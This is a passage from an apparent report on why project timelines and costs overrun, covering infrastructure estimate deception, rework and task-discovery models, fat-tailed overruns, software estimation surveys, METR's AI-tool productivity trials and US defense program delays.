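The interviews are better evidence of deception, because selection cannot explain a planner's admission that he changed the numbers. But Wachs studied only a few cases and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof either and called for interviews or surveys covering many more projects.

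### Scope change and the critics

Other critics think that both sides of this argument pay too little attention to what happens after the estimate. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, quoted by the transport news site TransportXtra, distinguish two schools. "Evolutionists" attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope and definition between inception and completion, while "psycho-strategists" attribute them to deception, the planning fallacy and unjustified optimism in the first estimate.

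Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attack the 2002 study's methods and conclusions in *Debunking ‘fake news’ in a post-truth era*. According to Forster (2018), in *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, they say that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main explanations. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) extend the criticism to the planning fallacy in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, arguing that the data behind it rest on methodological artifacts and that its supporters feel a "compulsion to theorize".

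Wachs's interviews provide some evidence of dishonesty, but scope changes make it hard to infer dishonesty from an overrun. The builders of the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, added safer road crossings, better sidewalks and new fences after the original design, so the difference between the first estimate and the final cost includes the cost of these additions.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had already replied to this objection, arguing that promoters routinely leave out safety and environmental work that they will have to include later, then add it gradually once the project is under way. On this view, some changes of scope are part of the deception. The reply is convincing for work that any competent engineer would have foreseen, such as a crossing barrier, but much less so for an extra station that a town requests three years later.

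Swedish records give the evolutionists some support. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed projects from their first appearance in the national plan and found that almost all of the cost growth came before construction, while planners were still settling the design. Projects finished between 2004 and 2022 cost only 4 percent more on average than the estimate at the final go-ahead. Before that point, costs grew modestly for most projects and enormously for a minority.

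Eliasson sees little reason for Sweden's Transport Administration to understate costs, because its budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects, though the towns and companies that want a new line do have a reason to understate them. The government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so planners have little incentive to economise, and a municipality whose cooperation they need can demand expensive extras. A research programme that can't easily be cancelled may grow in the same way, with each added question delaying the final result.

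None of these studies measured delay, but *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) includes the timeframe among the things that institutions misrepresent to obtain funding. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that competition for scarce funds makes such misrepresentation rational. Researchers who compete for grants could have the same motive to promise early results, although data on construction budgets cannot show how often they act on it.

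### Correcting each kind of estimate

If skew is the only problem, the planner can keep her median estimates, but she should add up means to find how long a series of tasks will take on average, and use a percentile of the total if she has to promise a date. For the ten-task project, she would budget 12 months and promise 14. She needs σ for tasks of this kind, which she can estimate from the spread of past overrun ratios.

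When a project was selected because its estimate was short, the estimate needs shrinkage towards the typical duration of similar projects. The shift is larger when estimation errors are large compared with the true variation among projects. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate gets a weight of τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²) and the typical duration gets the rest, where τ is the standard deviation of the projects' true durations and σ is that of the estimation errors.

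In the funder's case, σ was 0.5 and τ was zero because the projects were all the same length. The estimate should therefore get no weight, and the forecast should be 24 months. If the projects had varied as much as the errors, with τ also at 0.5, the 13.4-month estimate and the 24-month figure would each get half the weight, and the forecast would be √(13.4 × 24), or about 18 months.

Shrinking estimates towards a typical value can also change which option looks best. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post that recommends this method, imagines ten boxes of gold coins with imprecise labels. One label reads 50 and is accurate to within a coin. The other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the better choice. Another commenter objects that it is not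 obvious what typical value to use. For a new kind of research, there may be few similar projects from which to estimate it.

Strategic estimates are harder to correct from outside because applicants, like Jørgensen's project leaders, can offset any standard addition they know about. A stricter approval threshold doesn't help either, because it increases the bias from selection, as Eliasson and Fosgerau show. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* recommends changing the incentives instead, by making the institution that proposes a project share financial responsibility for it and rewarding planners whose estimates were realistic.

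Eliasson thinks the cause of an underestimate matters less than this suggests. Whatever the cause, his remedy is to investigate more projects than the government will build and cancel those that turn out badly. That is good advice for a government choosing railways, but it doesn't help someone who has only a published completion date and wants to know how far to trust it.

For that reader, the overrun ratio of similar past projects already includes the effects of skew, merge delay, selection and incentives, so adding a separate allowance for each would count them twice. But the ratio applies only to projects selected in a similar way. If the funder finds a ratio of 1.8 in its finished projects and applies it to all five proposals, the winner's estimate rises from 13.4 months to 24, which is correct. The longest estimate rises from 42.9 months to 77, although that project would also have taken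 24.

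## How unforeseen work lengthens novel projects

Skew, selection and misrepresentation can all make a project late even when its plan lists every task. Teams building something new usually also discover tasks that nobody knew about at the time of the estimate.

### Risks missing from the register

Project managers often list foreseeable risks in a table called a risk register, with a probability and a likely delay for each. Suppose a laboratory plans a 12-month experiment. It estimates a 30 percent chance that the equipment will arrive two months late and a 20 percent chance that a key engineer will leave, which would delay the work by three months. Multiplying each probability by its delay gives 0.6 months for each risk, so the laboratory adds 1.2 months and plans for 13.2 months.

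Five months in, the team discovers that its main instrument is sensitive to room temperature, and spends four months rebuilding it. The risk register did not list this problem, so the contingency included no time for it. More accurate probabilities for the two listed risks would not have corrected that omission.

In *A conceptual framework for tackling knowable unknown unknowns in project management*, Ramasesh and Browning describe the risks in the register as known unknowns, which are uncertainties a planner can assign probabilities to. The faulty instrument is an unknown unknown, an obstacle nobody had identified at the time of the estimate. Kim (2012) points out in *Characterizing unknown unknowns* that project risk management has traditionally left these out. The laboratory could add a general reserve for them, but it would have to base the reserve's size on how much extra work came up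 in similar projects.

Browning (2019), in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects*, says that many unknown unknowns, perhaps most, were knowable in advance. Investigations of disasters and overruns commonly find that someone on the project had the crucial information but it never reached the people in charge. *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management*, by Browning and Ramasesh in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes many unknown unknowns as "things no one has bothered to find out". Planners resist paying to investigate a project that may never go ahead, and once it does, managers feel they are already behind and want to start. Browning adds that some organisations prefer to ignore uncertainty or reward people for doing so.

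Surprises are therefore more likely in projects where people start in a hurry, communicate badly or have reasons to keep quiet. Browning and Ramasesh recommend looking for the knowable ones by modelling the project's parts, working through scenarios, using checklists and mining data. A technician who had used the same instrument in a warmer room might have warned the laboratory. Hindsight probably makes such warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators already know which one mattered. Some surprises, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run, cannot be found in advance.

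### A model of task discovery

Suppose a plan lists N tasks of equal size, and finishing a task reveals r new ones on average. The planned tasks reveal rN new tasks, those reveal another r²N, and so on. The total is N(1 + r + r² + …), which equals N/(1 − r) if r is below 1.

| New tasks revealed per finished task (r) | Total work ÷ planned work | A plan of 20 tasks becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 25 tasks |
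| 0.5 | 2 | 40 tasks |
| 0.8 | 5 | 100 tasks |
| 1 or more | No finite average | No finite average |

When r is 1, each round of new tasks is on average as large as the last, so the expected total is infinite and no finite multiple of the plan is right on average. A particular project may still end if enough tasks happen to reveal no new ones.

If each hour of work, planned or unplanned, uncovers an average of r hours of unforeseen work, the total work is 1/(1 − r) times the planned amount. A contingency of 20 percent therefore covers an r of only about 0.17. Errors in estimating r matter more when r is high. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 14 percent to the total work, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total.

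A planner who is unsure of r will underestimate the average multiplier by using the average value of r. If r is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the multiplier is equally likely to be 1.25 or 5, so it averages about 3.1. Using the average r of 0.5 would only double the plan.

Once work has started, a team can estimate r from its own records. If it has finished 30 tasks and discovered 12 that nobody had planned, r is about 0.4. The remaining work will then be about 1.7 times (1 ÷ 0.6) what the current task list shows. Both estimates will be too low if the team did the routine tasks first. The multiplier applies to the amount of work rather than elapsed time, since a larger team may be able to do several new tasks at once.

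### Work that only looks finished

In the model, the team notices each new task immediately, but in real projects errors can stay hidden for a long time. Modellers represent this as the rework cycle in system dynamics, a method of simulating how quantities build up and drain away. In *The Rework Cycle*, Cooper (1993) describes this cycle, drawing on his consulting firm's simulations of dozens of development projects.

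Cooper defines the quality of a team's work as the fraction that will never need redoing. The rest contains undiscovered errors but counts as done. Testing or later design work exposes the errors months or even years later, when other work may already depend on the faulty part. The team then redoes that part, again imperfectly. At a quality of 0.2, a piece of work needs five passes on average, the same total as the task-discovery model gives for an r of 0.8.

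Suppose a team makes 100 drawings in 12 months at a quality of 0.5, and checks them only at the end. At month 12 it reports that the drawings are complete. The check finds 50 faulty ones, the team redoes them, the next check finds 25 faulty, and so on, until the team has done the equivalent of 200 drawings. At the same pace that takes 24 months, so the project was half done when the team reported that it had finished.

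When checking continues throughout a project, the reported percentage of work completed tends to stop rising. One of Cooper's clients had a thousand people working on a new system and thought it was about 70 percent complete. A year later the client's estimate was still about 70 percent, and the client called this the "Lost Year". Cooper's analysis put the real figure at about 30 percent at the start of that year and 60 percent at the end. Much of that progress consisted of correcting work the client had already counted as done. The same mechanism produces what Cooper calls the 90 percent syndrome, in which an honest manager reports 90 percent for a long time when the real figure is 75 or 80.

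The amount of rework varied greatly by type of project. Commercial software needed at most about one and a half full rounds of rework, while electronic systems needed between one and nine. Advanced military aerospace projects typically needed at least four. These figures are probably too high for projects in general because, as Cooper acknowledges, managers rarely call in consultants when a project is going well.

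Finding errors sooner shortens a project even if the team makes just as many. Cooper reports that teams typically took between a quarter and three quarters of the scheduled design time to discover their errors. One client began testing its prototype much earlier, which made testing more expensive but reduced the project's total time and cost. In a 2007 survey of the field, James Lyneis and David Ford list managers' attempts to rescue a late schedule, such as adding staff, as another driver of project behaviour. New staff may make more mistakes at first, which would create more rework.

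Research is vulnerable to the same problem, because a group can spend a year building on a result that turns out to be wrong.

### Iteration or parallel attempts

*Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture* (2006), a working paper by Christoph Loch and colleagues, observes that many startups substantially change their business models before succeeding, because they encounter influences nobody could have planned for. Loch and his colleagues distinguish between trying one approach and revising it after learning what goes wrong, and running several approaches in parallel and keeping the best.

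Suppose three methods each take a year to try and each have an independent 50 percent chance of working. Three teams working in parallel have an 87.5 percent chance of finding at least one method that works within the year, and they use three team-years of labor. One team trying the methods one after another has the same chance of success but takes 1.75 years on average.

Iteration does better if the team can learn from failures. If a failed first attempt raises the second attempt's chance of success to 80 percent, one team has a 90 percent chance of succeeding within two years and uses 1.5 team-years on average. Parallel attempts therefore make most sense when time is short, or when a failure in one approach doesn't help the team fix the next. They also avoid merge delay, because the project needs only one of them to succeed.

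### Fat tails

The task-discovery model may also explain why a few projects overrun enormously. Suppose r varies between projects and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Half of all projects will then need more than twice the planned work, one in ten more than ten times, and one in a hundred more than a hundred times. This distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average, which in this case is infinite. However many finished projects a researcher averages, a later one will eventually be large enough to raise the average again.

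In a power law, the chance of exceeding a large overrun ratio x is proportional to 1/x^α. A lower α means a fatter tail. The average is finite only when α is above 1, and the variance, a standard measure of spread, only when α is above 2. A lognormal distribution always has a finite average, although a very spread-out one can look much like a power law.

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) compares cost overruns across 11,011 projects. Among project types that repeat standard modules, 8.3 percent of projects exceeded their budgets by more than half, compared with 18.7 percent among other types. The tail exponent α, which is lower when extreme overruns are more common, was 2.63 for the modular types and 0.97 for the others. An α of 0.97 implies an infinite average overrun, but an estimate slightly above 1 would make the average finite. Repetition probably helps because the first module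 reveals most of the unforeseen work in the others, but research involves much less repetition.

In a small sample, one extreme case can noticeably change the average. *Regression to the Tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2020) found an average cost overrun of 172 percent and a median of 118 percent for 19 Olympic Games. Without Montreal 1976, which overran by 720 percent, the average would be about 142 percent. The abstract says that Olympic costs have an infinite mean, but the two power laws the paper examined in detail for the overruns had α values of about 1.2 and 1.6, which imply a finite mean. A lognormal curve also fitted the data. Host cities overspend partly because they cannot postpone the opening ceremony, whereas a research group with a fixed grant is more likely to finish late.

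Small samples usually understate the average overrun when a few projects overrun by far more than the rest. Suppose 98 percent of projects take 1.2 times as long as planned and 2 percent take 20 times as long. The true average is about 1.6 times the planned duration. About four in five samples of ten projects will contain no extreme case and will average 1.2, while a sample with one extreme case will average about 3.1. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) uses a large dataset for this reason.

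The median is 1.2 in nearly all of these samples, so a planner with only a few past projects can estimate the median overrun much more accurately than the mean. But she can't tell much about how bad the worst overruns are. The projects with the worst overruns are also the most likely to be unfinished when someone collects the data.

### The hiding hand

If planners could foresee all this extra work, they might never start, which the economist Albert Hirschman thought would often be a loss. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), based on 11 projects, he argued that people underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to overcome them. Their ignorance then helps, because they take on worthwhile projects that they would otherwise have refused. He called this the principle of the hiding hand.

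One of Hirschman's examples was the Karnaphuli Paper Mill in what is now Bangladesh. Most of the bamboo meant to supply its pulp died, and the managers found other sources. However, the mill later failed, as did several of his other apparent successes.

Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, tested the hiding hand principle on 2,062 infrastructure projects. He reasoned that if the hiding hand is typical, as Hirschman claimed, unexpected benefits should usually outweigh unexpected costs. This happened in only about a fifth of the projects. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the opposite pattern, in which planners underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, the "malevolent hiding hand".

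Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called the test a straw man because it ignored benefits over a project's whole life, unintended effects and people's problem-solving abilities. In his own sample of 161 World Bank projects, 13 percent fitted the hiding hand and 3 percent the malevolent version. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that these figures came from project supervisors' recollections. They rated performance from 1 to 7, and Ika counted 4 to 7 as success, so even random answers would have produced more successes than failures. These problems seriously weaken Ika's evidence, but they do not answer his complaint about missing benefits.

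Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, addressed that complaint by estimating the benefits of 43 dams over 40 years of operation. A third of the dams overran their budgets but still made a net gain, while 21 percent overran and made a loss. The results also favored the hiding hand on Flyvbjerg's own test, since benefits averaged 1.81 times the estimates and costs 1.55 times. The choice of projects therefore explains at least part of the disagreement. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins caution that the World Bank appraises its projects unusually well, so the results may be worse elsewhere.

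A dam that overruns and still pays off does not show that ignorance helped. If its planners had known the true cost and benefits, they would have had good reason to build it anyway. Ignorance helps only when planners who foresaw the problems would have missed the solutions and wrongly rejected the project. None of these researchers could observe what the planners would have decided had they foreseen the problems.

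Hirschman's argument is a reason to start some projects despite expecting trouble, but not to trust their planned completion dates. Even in his successful cases, the managers had to spend time solving difficulties they had not foreseen.

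## How accurate software estimates are

Since the early 1980s, researchers have been asking software companies how much work their projects took compared with their estimates.

### Surveys of finished projects

Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, compared ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. Three of the surveys that measured cost overruns reported similar figures, with a median of 34 percent in one and averages of 33 percent in the other two. From the surveys and some case studies, Moløkken and Jørgensen estimated that projects overran their planned effort and cost by 30 to 40 percent on average. Excluding one disputed report, the surveys found that 61 to 70 percent of projects went over budget and 65 to 80 percent finished late.

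Apart from the disputed report, only one of the surveys gave an average schedule overrun. It was based on interviews with managers at 23 large American organisations about 72 projects, which lasted 10.5 months on average. The projects ran 22 percent over schedule on average. Sixty-five percent finished late and 4 percent finished early.

Many overruns were small. In a survey of 598 Dutch organisations, 70 percent of projects went over budget, but only 28 percent did so by a tenth or more. Among projects of more than 200 person-months, 55 percent went over by at least that much. A Canadian survey that left out small projects found that 58 percent overran by more than 20 percent. The American managers, however, reported overruns equally often for small, medium and large projects, so it is unclear from these surveys whether project size affects overruns.

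None of the surveys used a random sample. Some researchers wrote to members of a professional society, and others asked each manager to suggest more managers. Where the response rate is known, 22 to 51 percent of the people contacted replied. Most respondents filled in a questionnaire about their own organisation's projects, and Moløkken and Jørgensen suspect that managers under-report overruns and blame customers too readily for them. When one survey asked software managers to rate 24 causes of inaccurate estimates, frequent change requests from users came first. Overlooked tasks tied for second place with users' failure to understand their own requirements.

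Later work gives similar figures. InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, reprinted from IEEE Software, puts the average overrun at around 30 percent and suggests that accuracy has changed little since the 1980s. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found a lower figure, a median of about 20 percent, perhaps because they included any project of at least 100 work-hours, whereas the projects in one of the earlier surveys averaged 102 person-months.

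### The CHAOS figures

The best-known report on software overruns, the 1994 CHAOS survey by the Standish Group, an American consultancy, is disputed. It put the average cost overrun of software projects at 189 percent, a figure that government reports and researchers quoted for years.

Standish's figure of 189 percent for software cost overruns is ambiguous. One Standish text says that projects overran their estimates by 189 percent, which means they cost 2.89 times the estimate. Another says that they cost 189 percent of their estimates, or 1.89 times the estimate. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken could not establish which was meant. When they recalculated the average overrun from Standish's own breakdown, they got about 89 percent, so Standish may have misread its own result.

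Even 89 percent is far above what other surveys found. Standish left successful projects out of the average, but they made up only 16 percent of its sample. If they had all come in exactly on budget, including them would lower the average for completed projects to about 68 percent. The questionnaire also seems to have had no category for projects that cost less than planned. The most serious problem is that, according to a later Standish report, the company had asked IT executives to share "failure stories", and a sample collected that way cannot show how projects usually turn out.

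Standish refused to explain how it chose its projects, saying that this would be like giving away its business. Its later surveys reported average overruns of 142 percent in 1996, 69 percent in 1998, 45 percent in 2000 and 43 percent in 2002. The whole industry is unlikely to have halved its overruns between 1996 and 1998. Jørgensen and Moløkken think Standish's samples may have become more representative instead.

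One review used the inflated figure to excuse a project that had cost about two and a half times its estimate, arguing that the industry average was worse.

*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect what had happened. It also argues that managing by these definitions corrupts good estimation. Standish counts a project as successful if it delivers everything specified within its budget and schedule, so a company can improve its score by doubling its estimates.

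Even if the CHAOS figures are wrong, the true average may not be 33 percent. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* reports that IT cost overruns follow a power law, so surveys of a hundred or so projects may well understate the average. That paper is about cost, however, and delays may not have as fat a tail.

### Estimates that follow the client

Software professionals' estimates shift towards a figure the client has mentioned, even when the client has told them to ignore it. Participants in one such study said the client's expectation had affected them only a little or not at all. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen know of no warning that removes the effect. In one experiment, estimates moved towards the client's figure of two months even though the client called it only a guess and admitted having no experience of software. Wording can have a similar effect. Developers gave much lower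 estimates for a task described as a "minor extension" than for the same task described as new functionality.

People may be more careful when real money is involved. To test this, Jørgensen and a colleague paid software companies for second opinions on the effort projects would need, and added anchoring information to half the project descriptions. The anchoring effect was somewhat weaker than in the laboratory. It was strongest when the description said that the work should be finished within three weeks of starting. Companies that read this estimated less effort, although a tight deadline tends to increase total effort because more people have to coordinate their work.

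A Norwegian public agency announced a budget of €25 million when it invited bids for a software system, and most of the bids were close to that amount. The project cost around €80 million and the agency cancelled it, though it later restarted the work and got a good system. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen present this as a case of anchoring, but the bidders also wanted the contract and may have known that their figures were too low.

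Estimators can also anchor on their own previous answer. Professionals who had just estimated a large task gave a median of 195 hours for a medium-sized one, while those who had just estimated a small task gave 95 hours for the same work. The unit they use also affects their estimates. In an experiment with 74 professionals, those who answered in workdays gave the equivalent of 88 hours for a small task and 335 for a larger one, while those who answered in hours gave 45 and 224.

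A funder can avoid some of these effects by asking for a time estimate before mentioning the length of the grant, and by asking for it in months.

### Ranges that are too narrow

When estimators give a range instead of a single number, it is usually too narrow. Before a programming assignment, students gave a minimum time they were 99 percent sure they would exceed and a maximum they were 99 percent sure they would not. If their confidence had been justified, about 2 percent of them would have finished outside their range, but 43 percent did.

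In another study, software professionals estimated the effort a project would need by giving ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the actual figure. Only 10 percent of the individual ranges did, compared with 40 percent of the ranges that teams gave after discussing the project. Because everyone estimated the same project, these results overstate how often such ranges miss if that project happened to go unusually badly.

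Another experiment avoids that difficulty because it does not depend on outcomes. Researchers asked four groups for ranges at confidence levels of 50, 75, 90 and 99 percent. A 99 percent range should be much wider than a 50 percent range, but all four groups gave ranges of about the same width. People seem to give reasonable low and high figures whatever confidence level they are asked for. In software work, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's rule of thumb is that such ranges contain the actual figure 50 to 70 percent of the time. Someone given a "90 percent" range by a developer should therefore expect the outcome to fall outside it at least 30 percent of the time, unless the developer calculated the range from past records.

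Managers make overconfidence worse by rewarding narrow ranges. In one study, managers compared two developers who both claimed 90 percent confidence in their ranges. One developer's wide ranges contained the outcome 80 percent of the time, while the other's narrower ranges did so only 60 percent of the time. Most of the managers thought the developer with the narrower ranges was more skilled and even knew more about the task's uncertainty.

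Overconfidence of this kind can be expensive. A client offered to split the cost of any work beyond the estimate equally with a consultancy. The consultancy proposed instead that the client pay a larger share of the first 30 percent over the estimate and nothing after that. The overrun exceeded 30 percent, and the consultancy lost a large sum. The client suffered too, because quality fell and the two sides kept arguing about which features the contract covered.

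Someone who estimates a job at 100 hours can say how likely it is to take between 50 and 200 hours, instead of supplying a range for a given confidence level. Studies have found that people are much less overconfident with this method when the range is wide, but no less overconfident when it is narrow.

### Judgment, models and averages

The surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed gave no evidence that formal models were more accurate than expert judgment, even though a client's remark cannot bias a formula. Few companies used such models (between 13 and 26 percent). The Dutch projects that used function point analysis, a formal method that estimates effort from a count of the functions a program has to perform, had larger overruns than the others. The method may not have caused this, since companies may turn to a formal model when a project is large or difficult.

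Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen think complex models are often inaccurate because they fit past projects too closely. In 97 comparisons from fields other than time prediction, complex models had 27 percent more error on average than simple ones. They recommend a simple model based on the organisation's own records, such as the average number of hours per feature.

The records still have to come from typical projects. One government organisation completed a software project very efficiently with an exceptionally skilled team, then used the time it had taken as the estimate for a similar project. The second team was more ordinary, its project overran badly, and the organisation had to cut the project's scope.

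Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, compared human and model estimates for 145 finished projects. The human estimates were the first ones made for each project at the time, and on average they were too high or too low by a factor of about 1.27. Three statistical models did much worse. Giving the human estimate and the three models equal weight raised the typical error to a factor of about 1.58.

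The comparison was somewhat unfair because the models had only one measure of each project's size, while the human estimators presumably knew more. The project teams may also have adjusted their work to fit the estimate.

The average of two estimates can be less accurate than the better one alone. Suppose both are unbiased, the root-mean-square error is 1 for the better estimate and k for the other, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The mean squared error of the average is (1 + k² + 2ρk)/4, which is below 1 only if k² + 2ρk is less than 3. Averaging therefore helps if the worse estimate's root-mean-square error is larger by less than about 46 percent when ρ is 0.3, or about 5 percent when ρ is 0.9.

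In Ihsine and Ihsine's data, the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.92 with each other and only 0.31 to 0.34 with the human errors. The models were therefore nearly one estimate counted three times, and averaging them equally with the human estimate gave them three quarters of the total weight. Setting the weights from past errors produced a combined estimate nearly as accurate as the human estimate alone.

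Ihsine and Ihsine also tried combining models in three other datasets, which had no human estimates. This reduced the error by 1 to 9 percent, but the gains were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A research group with one forecaster who has a good record should not combine her forecasts with several weaker ones.

### METR's trial of AI tools

Developers who use AI tools also have to estimate how much time the tools will save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well developers do this.

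METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to take part in a study. They contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 tasks from these projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on the task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers reported their own times and recorded their screens so that the researchers could check that they had followed the rules.

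Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24 percent. Afterward, they estimated that it had reduced the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, needed 119, and afterwards believed they had needed 80. If their forecasts for work without AI were accurate, their forecasts for work with AI had an overrun ratio of about 1.57.

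Their estimates hardly changed with experience, but they never did the same task both ways, so they had no direct comparison for each time. Outsiders with less reason to be optimistic were no more accurate. Economists who had read a detailed description of the study predicted a 39 percent reduction in time, and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent.

The sample was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent. The developers also knew their projects very well, so an AI tool could help them less. Fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might have caused the slowdown and found evidence that five had contributed. They warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

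METR began a second experiment with newer AI tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the original developers took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

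METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The experiment therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to keep people who disliked the rules. Task times were also harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

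METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. Neither experiment supports cutting a research team's schedule by a specific percentage. The first experiment does show that developers can be wrong even about whether a tool is saving them time, so a team that plans to finish sooner because of AI should check the saving against its own recorded times.

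### Effort, cost and calendar time

Wages make up most of the cost of many software projects, so effort and cost overruns tend to be similar. Schedule overruns can be larger, for example when people leave for other work, or smaller. In the survey of 72 American projects, the median cost overrun was 34 percent, while the schedule overrun was 22 percent. Managers may have added staff to limit the delay.

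An experiment with Lego shows how that could happen. Teams of two needed 36 person-minutes to build a model, and teams of four needed 53, about half as much again. If everyone worked throughout, the larger teams still finished sooner, in about 13 minutes instead of 18.

The figures below are therefore not interchangeable. The calendar-time figures are the most relevant to a research timeline, but they come from the fewest surveys.

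| What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Median overrun of about 20% in projects of at least 100 work-hours | Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen |
| Effort | Typical error of a factor of 1.27, in either direction, in 145 projects | Ihsine and Ihsine |
| Effort and cost | Average overrun of 30–40% | Moløkken and Jørgensen |
| Cost | 61–70% of projects over budget in three surveys | Moløkken and Jørgensen |
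| Cost | Average overrun of 89% or 189% (CHAOS 1994, disputed) | Jørgensen and Moløkken |
| Calendar time | Overrun of 22% in one survey of 72 projects | Moløkken and Jørgensen |
| Calendar time | 65–80% of projects late in two surveys | Moløkken and Jørgensen |

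## Schedule slippage in defense and space development

Weapons and spacecraft projects often depend on unproven technology, which makes them closer to research than most software projects are. Economists began comparing the planned and actual dates of these projects in the 1950s.

### Weapons of the 1950s

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, relied on predictions about new weapons and wanted to know how far to trust them. The RAND study *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962) took ten systems from a group of 22 military aircraft and missiles and compared early predictions of when they would become operational with the actual dates.

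All ten systems were late, by two years on average. They took between 1.1 and 2.5 times as long as estimated, with an average of 1.5. Where the records were unclear, Marshall and Meckling chose the dates that gave the smallest reasonable errors, so the true ratios may have been higher. Multiplying every estimate by 1.5 would have removed the average bias, but the worst system would still have been more than three years late.

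Marshall and Meckling argued that errors grow with the technical advance a project attempts, but their figures on this cover only production costs. Technical experts rated the advance in each of the 22 systems as small, medium or large. After adjustments for inflation and the number of units built, systems cost on average 1.3 to 1.4 times their early estimates for small advances, 1.7 to 1.8 times for medium ones and 3.4 to 5.0 times for large ones, depending on which of two analysts made the adjustments. The experts may have known which programs had gone badly when they rated them. Marshall and Meckling said only that time predictions tended to be more accurate for less ambitious projects.

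Cost overruns are an imperfect guide to delays. In *The weapons acquisition process* (1962), a Harvard Business School study of twelve weapon programs and seven commercial developments, Peck and Scherer noted that programs with longer delays tended to have larger cost overruns. Williamson cites a correlation of 0.57 between delays and cost overruns in weapons programs, which means that cost overruns account for only about a third of the variation in delays.

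Schedules slipped partly because the armed forces enforced performance requirements more strictly than dates or budgets. When a guidance system didn't work, the contractor usually spent more and delivered later instead of supplying a worse missile. Contractors also had good reason to promise early dates, since optimism helped them win approval and the penalties for it were small.

Marshall and Meckling's definition of development excludes basic research and the first experimental tests of new ideas. It covers work on a jet aircraft, for example, but not on the first jet engine. They did not consider the excluded work any more predictable.

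### Five decades of major programs

In *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades*, Jones, White and colleagues (2023) examined 120 of the US Defense Department's largest programs. The programs took an average of 8.6 years to get from Milestone B, usually considered a program's official start, to initial operational capability, when the first units can use and maintain the system.

Schedule growth in these figures is the delay divided by the actual duration, not the estimated one. A program that was planned for six years and took eight therefore has a schedule growth of 25 percent and an overrun ratio of 1.33. The last column of the table converts the median schedule growth to overrun ratios.

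| Decade of Milestone B | Programs | Median schedule growth | Equivalent overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 12 | 24% | 1.32 |
| 1980s | 21 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 1990s | 27 | 21% | 1.27 |
| 2000s | 35 | 21% | 1.27 |
| 2010s | 25 | 8% | 1.09 |

The conversion is uncertain. The paper reports schedule growth of about 240 percent for a mine-resistant vehicle program, but a delay cannot exceed 100 percent of the actual duration unless the estimated date came before the official start. If Jones and colleagues sometimes divided by the planned duration, a median of 21 percent could mean a ratio as low as 1.21.

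The differences between decades were small enough to be due to chance, despite repeated reforms of defense purchasing. The low figure for the 2010s is probably too favorable, because 23 of those 25 programs were ongoing and some of their dates may still slip. The sample also leaves out 26 terminated programs.

Jones and colleagues suspect that officials keep initial cost estimates low to make budgets more palatable. They point out that costs kept growing even as the growth varied less between programs, which suggests a consistent bias more than poor estimating. But schedule growth did not become less variable, so this argument does not apply to schedules.

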